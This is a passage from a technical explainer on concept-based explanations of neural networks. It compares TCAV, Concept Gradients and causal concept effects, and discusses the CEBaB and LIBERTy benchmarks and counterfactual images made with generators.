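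The curve and the straight line start and end at the same activations, so the total change in the output is the same along both. The route matters for a partial change, such as moving from Monday to Tuesday on the way to Thursday. At each point of the curve, the concept displacement is s′(u) and the derivative of the output is ∇f·s′(u). This derivative can differ from the slope along the straight line, even at the starting point.

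Wurgaft and colleagues describe all this as a choice of how to measure length. The earlier formula used one matrix M everywhere, but here M can vary between activations. With ordinary length, the shortest route is a straight line. A second option counts a movement as shorter where natural activations are common and longer where they are rare, so that the shortest routes follow the curve. A third measures a movement by how much it changes the output probabilities.

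At each activation, the second option's M is a number times the identity, and multiplying M by a number doesn't change the shortest concept displacement. For a very small edit with a given concept function, the formula therefore gives the same displacement as Concept Gradients. Density changes the best route between distant activations, but we have to use s′(u) itself to get the derivative along the curve.

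The method can also change one concept while holding another fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk through it. They fitted a surface to the activations, with one coordinate for the row and one for the column. Moving along one coordinate changed the row while leaving the column almost the same, or vice versa.

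Staying on a fitted curve reduces the risk of unrealistic activations but doesn't remove it. Each point used to fit the curve is an average over several questions, and the points in between are interpolated, so there may be no single question that produces any of them. Replacing an activation with a point on the curve can also erase other information the activation contained about the question.

The tasks were also favourable, because the concepts had a known order and were themselves the answers. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested abstract concepts such as refusal or flattery, for which it is less clear what curve to fit. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn the geometry without labelled averages or a prescribed order, which removes one obstacle. Their method reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks, but its intermediate outputs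 were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

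## Causal effects of concepts through changed inputs

Editing an activation can put a network in a state that no real input would produce. We can avoid this by changing the concept in the process that produces the input, then running the whole model on the new input. For the gull, we would photograph a bird, dye its breast brown, photograph it again in the same pose and light, and compare the two scores. The comparison needs no probe, concept vector, or access to the model's layers.

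### Setting a concept and observing it

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the average result of such experiments a name, the causal concept effect. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)].

Here E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1 in every image, including those that would otherwise lack it. Without the "do", E[f | C = 1] is the average output for images that already contain the concept, which may differ from the rest in many other ways.

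Suppose cars and bicycles usually appear together in a set of street photographs, but a bicycle classifier ignores cars. Its average score will still be much higher for photographs with cars, because most of them also contain bicycles. If we erased the cars, the scores would stay the same, so the causal concept effect of "car" is zero.

Goyal and colleagues tested this in a controlled setting by training networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar never changed the network's prediction. The causal concept effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

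Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation caused TCAV's error. As with the red triangles discussed earlier, the concept vector for "red" probably also pointed towards "horizontal". Saturation is another possible cause. If the network's output probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1, a weak dependence on colour could give the score a positive slope without changing any prediction.

They repeated the experiment with different degrees of correlation, and also with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they pasted an object such as a dog. In these datasets they could make each change themselves and so measure the true effect:

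| Task | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The observed difference, E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0], is 0.21 in the first row, which is about what we would expect from a network that ignores colour. If the two classes are equally common, 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier of orientation would give a difference of 0.2.

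The TCAV column is on a different scale from the others because TCAV counts positive slopes and its neutral value is 0.5, so we can't say that a score of 0.96 overestimates an effect of 0.39. But a user who took 0.76 as a sign that colour matters would be wrong.

### The derivative for a continuous concept

The same idea gives a derivative for concepts that vary by degrees. Let X(c, u) be the input that the process produces when the concept has the value c, with u standing for everything else that affects the input, such as the pose, the light and the camera. If we hold u fixed and raise c by a small amount δ, the input moves by about δ ∂X/∂c and the output changes by about δ ∇f·∂X/∂c. Averaging over u gives

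d/dc E[f | do(C = c)] = E[∇f·∂X/∂c].

This requires f and X to be smooth. It also relies on the meaning of "do", since setting the concept leaves the distribution of u as it was. When we only observe the concept, the distribution p(u | c) can change with c, and the slope has a second term:

d/dc E[f | C = c] = E[∇f·∂X/∂c | C = c] + ∫ f(X(c, u)) ∂p(u | c)/∂c du.

The second term comes from comparing different kinds of input. If photographs of whiter birds tend to show more sea, this term includes the effect of the sea on the gull score.

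The vector ∂X/∂c is a concept displacement if the concept function g measures the concept correctly. The process that produces the inputs determines how the input moves when the concept changes, so it also determines the choice of displacement, which f and g leave open.

This displacement also avoids the disagreement between layers that affects TCAV and Concept Gradients. The change to the input determines how the activations move at every layer, so the derivative is the same whichever layer or coordinates are used to compute it.

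Texts can't change by infinitely small amounts, and neither can concepts that are either present or absent, so for these we have to use the difference between two outputs instead of a derivative. If a concept has meaningful intermediate degrees, integrating the derivative from c = 0 to c = 1 gives the causal concept effect.

### Consequences of the concept

Even when we know the process, we have to decide whether the concept's consequences count as part of its effect. Young western gulls are mottled brown, and over several years their breasts turn white and their bills yellow. Suppose a photograph consists of two numbers, the yellowness of the bill x₁ and the whiteness of the breast x₂. Each year of age adds one unit to x₁ and two units to x₂, and the gull score is 3x₁ + 2x₂.

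| Change | Displacement | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| One year older, and the breast whitens as usual | (1, 2) | 7 |
| One year older, with the breast held fixed | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Breast one unit whiter, at the same age | (0, 1) | 2 |

The total effect of age is 7, of which 4 comes from the whiter breast. The direct effect, with whiteness held fixed, is 3. The joint slopes discussed earlier also hold other named concepts fixed, so they correspond to direct effects.

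Observing the birds gives yet another number for whiteness. Suppose age has a variance of 1, and each year of age adds 2 units of whiteness. Other causes, uncorrelated with age, also add a variance of 1 to whiteness. A bird whose breast is one unit whiter is then 0.4 years older on average, so its score is higher by 2 + 3·0.4 = 3.2. Dyeing the breast one unit whiter would raise the score by only 2, because the bird's age would stay the same.

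*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) argues for total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts are listed. If age is the only concept on the list, its direct effect on the gull score is the full 7. Adding breast whiteness to the list lowers the direct effect to 3, and then adding bill yellowness lowers it to 0, although neither the classifier nor the birds have changed. The total effect is 7 in all three cases.

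That is a good reason to report total effects when the question is what happens as a gull ages. But someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the bill needs an effect that holds the breast fixed. To compute total effects, we also need to know which concepts influence which. If we wrongly believed that a white breast makes gulls older, we would give whiteness an effect of more than 2.

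### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Producing the changed inputs is usually the hardest part of measuring these effects. For text, people can do it by hand. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or not mentioned. A writer might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but leave the remarks about the waiter alone.

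The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five people rated it overall from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict the overall rating. For any pair of texts that differ in one aspect, the difference between a model's outputs estimates the individual causal concept effect, meaning the effect for that particular review. Averaging over pairs in which an aspect goes from negative to positive gave these results for BERT, an early language model:

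| Aspect | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned, but BERT's response to service is about 45 per cent larger than people's. A faithful explanation of BERT should give 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 is closer to how diners judge restaurants. Checking explanations against the model's own responses is an advantage over the bird benchmark for Concept Gradients, where the reference labels would be the same for every classifier.

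They had to adapt TCAV to include it, because its usual score describes a whole class rather than a single review. For each possible rating, they computed the slope of the model's output for that rating along the concept vector v, and used the list of slopes (∇f₁·v, …, ∇f₅·v) as the predicted effect. They compared this list with the measured change in the five outputs, using one distance that depends only on direction, one only on size, and one on both.

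A simple baseline did best overall. To predict how the model's output would change if a review called the food bad, it found another real review that did so and had the same other aspects, then took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two other methods, INLP and S-Learner, matched the best result on any of the distances, and TCAV was not one of them. INLP removes a concept from the activation by repeatedly finding directions that predict it and deleting them. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the output from the aspect labels.

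This result counts against TCAV as an estimate of what an edit will do, but part of the failure comes from the adaptation. Unlike the baseline, the adapted formula doesn't take the new value of the aspect as an input, so it gives the same prediction whether an editor changes praise of the food to criticism or deletes all mention of the food. TCAV's slopes are also per unit of distance in activation space, whereas the edits are large changes with no fixed length. A fairer test of the derivative would multiply each slope by how far the edit moves the activation along v.

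### Texts written by a language model

Human edits are expensive, and they only approximate what the reviewer would have written after a different visit to the restaurant. For example, a noisy dining room might also have made the service seem worse, but the editors had to leave the description of the service unchanged. CEBaB therefore measures the effect of changing one aspect while holding the others fixed.

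*LIBERTy* replaces the editors with an explicit causal model and a language model. To create a pair of texts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw values for all the concepts from equations that specify how each depends on the others and on random noise.
2. Choose a persona for the writer and a template for the text, and have GPT-4o write a text that expresses the concept values.
3. Change one concept, keep the noise the same, and recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one.
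4. Have GPT-4o write a new text from the new values, with the same persona and template and with no randomness in its choice of words.

The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the personal statements, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can also change the education the text describes. A classifier that rated applicants higher for education and didn't use gender would still show an effect of gender in this dataset. That is the correct total effect, but it wouldn't be evidence that the classifier rates equally qualified men and women differently.

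*LIBERTy* tested eight explanation methods on five models. One measure, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises an output more. Guessing would score about 0.5. The table also shows the average distance between the predicted and measured effects, which is 0 for a perfect method:

| Method | Order-faithfulness | Error |
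|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Match with a text that has the right concept values | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Delete the concept from the activation (one dataset only) | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The poor result for edits by a language model is surprising because earlier work had found that such edits beat matching on CEBaB. *LIBERTy*'s explanation is that people and language models both change as few words as possible when they edit, so a language model can do well on CEBaB by imitating the human editors. In the new datasets, the reference text is written from scratch and also reflects the consequences of the change. The editing prompts did allow for these consequences, but the language model had to guess them.

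Matching also had an advantage because the texts it drew on came from the same process as the reference texts. A user whose texts come from many different sources may not find such good matches. The best matching method was most accurate for DeBERTa, which is similar in kind to the model that did the matching. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 for DeBERTa, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o.

*LIBERTy* presents two examples for TCAV combined with ConceptSHAP, which found only one of the three most important concepts in each. Neither this benchmark nor CEBaB tested Concept Gradients.

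The causal models behind these texts are simplified, but they can still help explain a classifier. The classifier's response to a pair of texts is the same whether or not real nurses or applicants follow the models' equations. But changing the equations can change the average effect. A different link between gender and education would produce different pairs of texts, and so a different average effect of gender on the same classifier.

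### Images from a generator

Changing a concept in a photograph usually requires training a network to generate the new image. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code and a concept label into an image. They estimated the causal concept effect in two ways. They decoded a random code twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent. They also encoded a real photograph and decoded it with the concept reversed.

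The first way came close to the true effects. For the bars, it gave 0.59 and 0.44, where the true effects were 0.58 and 0.39. The second way gave 0.30 and 0.04. These large errors are a serious limitation because we would need the second way to explain a particular photograph.

A generator can also learn the correlations we want to remove. If most photographs of bicycles contain cars, a generator asked for a bicycle may produce a car as well. Goyal and colleagues propose checking that changing the class label has a large effect on the classifier and that changing a meaningless label has none. Their generator passed both checks on a set of coloured digits, but its estimates there were accurate, so it isn't clear that the checks would have caught the errors for the bars.

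Bjøru and colleagues combine an image generator with a causal model of the concepts. Given a photograph and a change to one concept, they use the causal model to calculate the probability of each combination of consequences. They generate an image for each combination, run the classifier on it, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that change the classifier's answer. The total is the probability of sufficiency, the probability that the change to the concept would have been enough to alter the answer.

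In one example, a network classified a woman in a photograph as young. When the generator aged her face but left her hair colour and lack of glasses unchanged, the network still classified her as young. It classified her as old if she also had grey hair or glasses. In the causal model, age makes both more likely, and the probability of sufficiency was 0.12, compared with 0 when hair and glasses were held fixed. Another network had classified some young women as unattractive. Giving them make-up changed its answer with a probability of 0.41 if make-up could alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.35 if it could not.

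They also compared these probabilities with TCAV scores. The table shows the results for changing the answer from "unattractive" to "attractive":

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
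| Add a pointy nose | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV scores for eyebrows. The first row is weak evidence for this, because a change can raise the score of nearly every face and still be too small to alter many classifications. The figures in the second row are harder to reconcile, because if removing arched eyebrows lowered the score of 99 per cent of men, it should not have made the network classify a fifth of them as attractive.

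The generator could cause some of the disagreement. Its training labels divided people into young and old, so when it changes the eyebrows on a middle-aged face labeled "young", it tends to make the face look younger too. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this can move a face across the classifier's decision boundary. The generator can't explain all of the disagreement, since removing a pointy nose changed no answers. Regenerating each face without changing any concept and counting the changed answers would show how large the problem is.

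The causal model is also uncertain. Bjøru and colleagues derived its arrows, including one from gender to smiling, partly from correlations and partly from a language model's output. Even if the arrows are right, data alone can only narrow a probability of this kind to a range. The range for make-up was 0.40 to 0.44, but for rare combinations of concepts it can extend from 0 to 1.

Newer generators should produce more realistic images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Users can switch a concept on or off, and the model changes the relevant parts of the image while respecting the correlations between features. This makes the image more plausible, but it may also mean that the belly whitens along with the breast. *Understanding and evaluating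 computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that changing a concept often requires either a representation that separates it from others or knowledge of the causal structure, but making images more realistic provides neither.

Goyal and colleagues' definition assumes that we can set one concept and leave the others alone, which they point out is impossible if the concepts exclude each other. A bird's bill can't become entirely red and stay entirely yellow. In such cases they compare two values, such as red and yellow, and the effect depends on which two are compared. Other changes are possible in principle but hard to carry out, such as replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position.

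### Whether Concept Gradients are causal

Bai and colleagues present Concept Gradients as a step from correlation towards causation. Conceptual sensitivity and Concept Gradients are both causal in the sense that they use the gradient ∇f, which describes how the output responds to a change in the input or activation. Neither method estimates this gradient from correlations. But under Goyal and colleagues' definition, the change in the input or activation must also be the one that changing the concept would produce.

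We can write down exactly how far Concept Gradients are from this. Earlier, we split the gradient of the output into λ∇g + r, where λ is the Concept Gradient and r is the leftover at right angles to ∇g. If g measures the concept correctly, then for a given input

causal derivative − Concept Gradient = r·∂X/∂c.

The two agree if the output depends on the input only through the concept, because r is then zero. They also agree if the real displacement is perpendicular to r, for example when it is the shortest displacement. Otherwise they differ, however small the change in the concept.

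For the ageing gull, the yellowness of the bill gives the age exactly, so g = x₁ is a perfect concept function. The Concept Gradient is 3, which is the direct effect of age. The leftover is (0, 2), so the total effect is 3 + (0, 2)·(1, 2) = 7. If bills also vary in colour for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1, the best linear predictor of age becomes (x₁ + 2x₂)/6 plus a constant. The Concept Gradient then rises to 8.4, which is neither the direct effect nor the total one, even though the classifier and the effect of a year of ageing on the photograph are unchanged.

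The experiments in favour of Concept Gradients don't settle whether they measure causal effects. In Bai and colleagues' test with known slopes, each concept controlled its own input, so the shortest displacement was also the causal one. The heart attack data are less favourable. The network's inputs were measurements from the time of admission and earlier medical records. If a second heart attack happens after admission, preventing it can't change those inputs, so ∂X/∂c and the causal effect on the network's prediction are both zero. Yet this complication had the highest Concept Gradient. The value can still describe how the prediction varies with early signs of a second heart attack, but those signs are a different concept from the heart attack itself.

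The formula shows that even small changes can require an analysis based on interventions, which Bai and colleagues call for only when changes are larger. A user could do a basic check with just a few pairs of photographs that differ slightly in the concept and in nothing else. For each pair, dividing the difference between the two photographs' activations by the change in the concept estimates the real displacement, and the dot product of that estimate with r estimates the error in the Concept Gradient.
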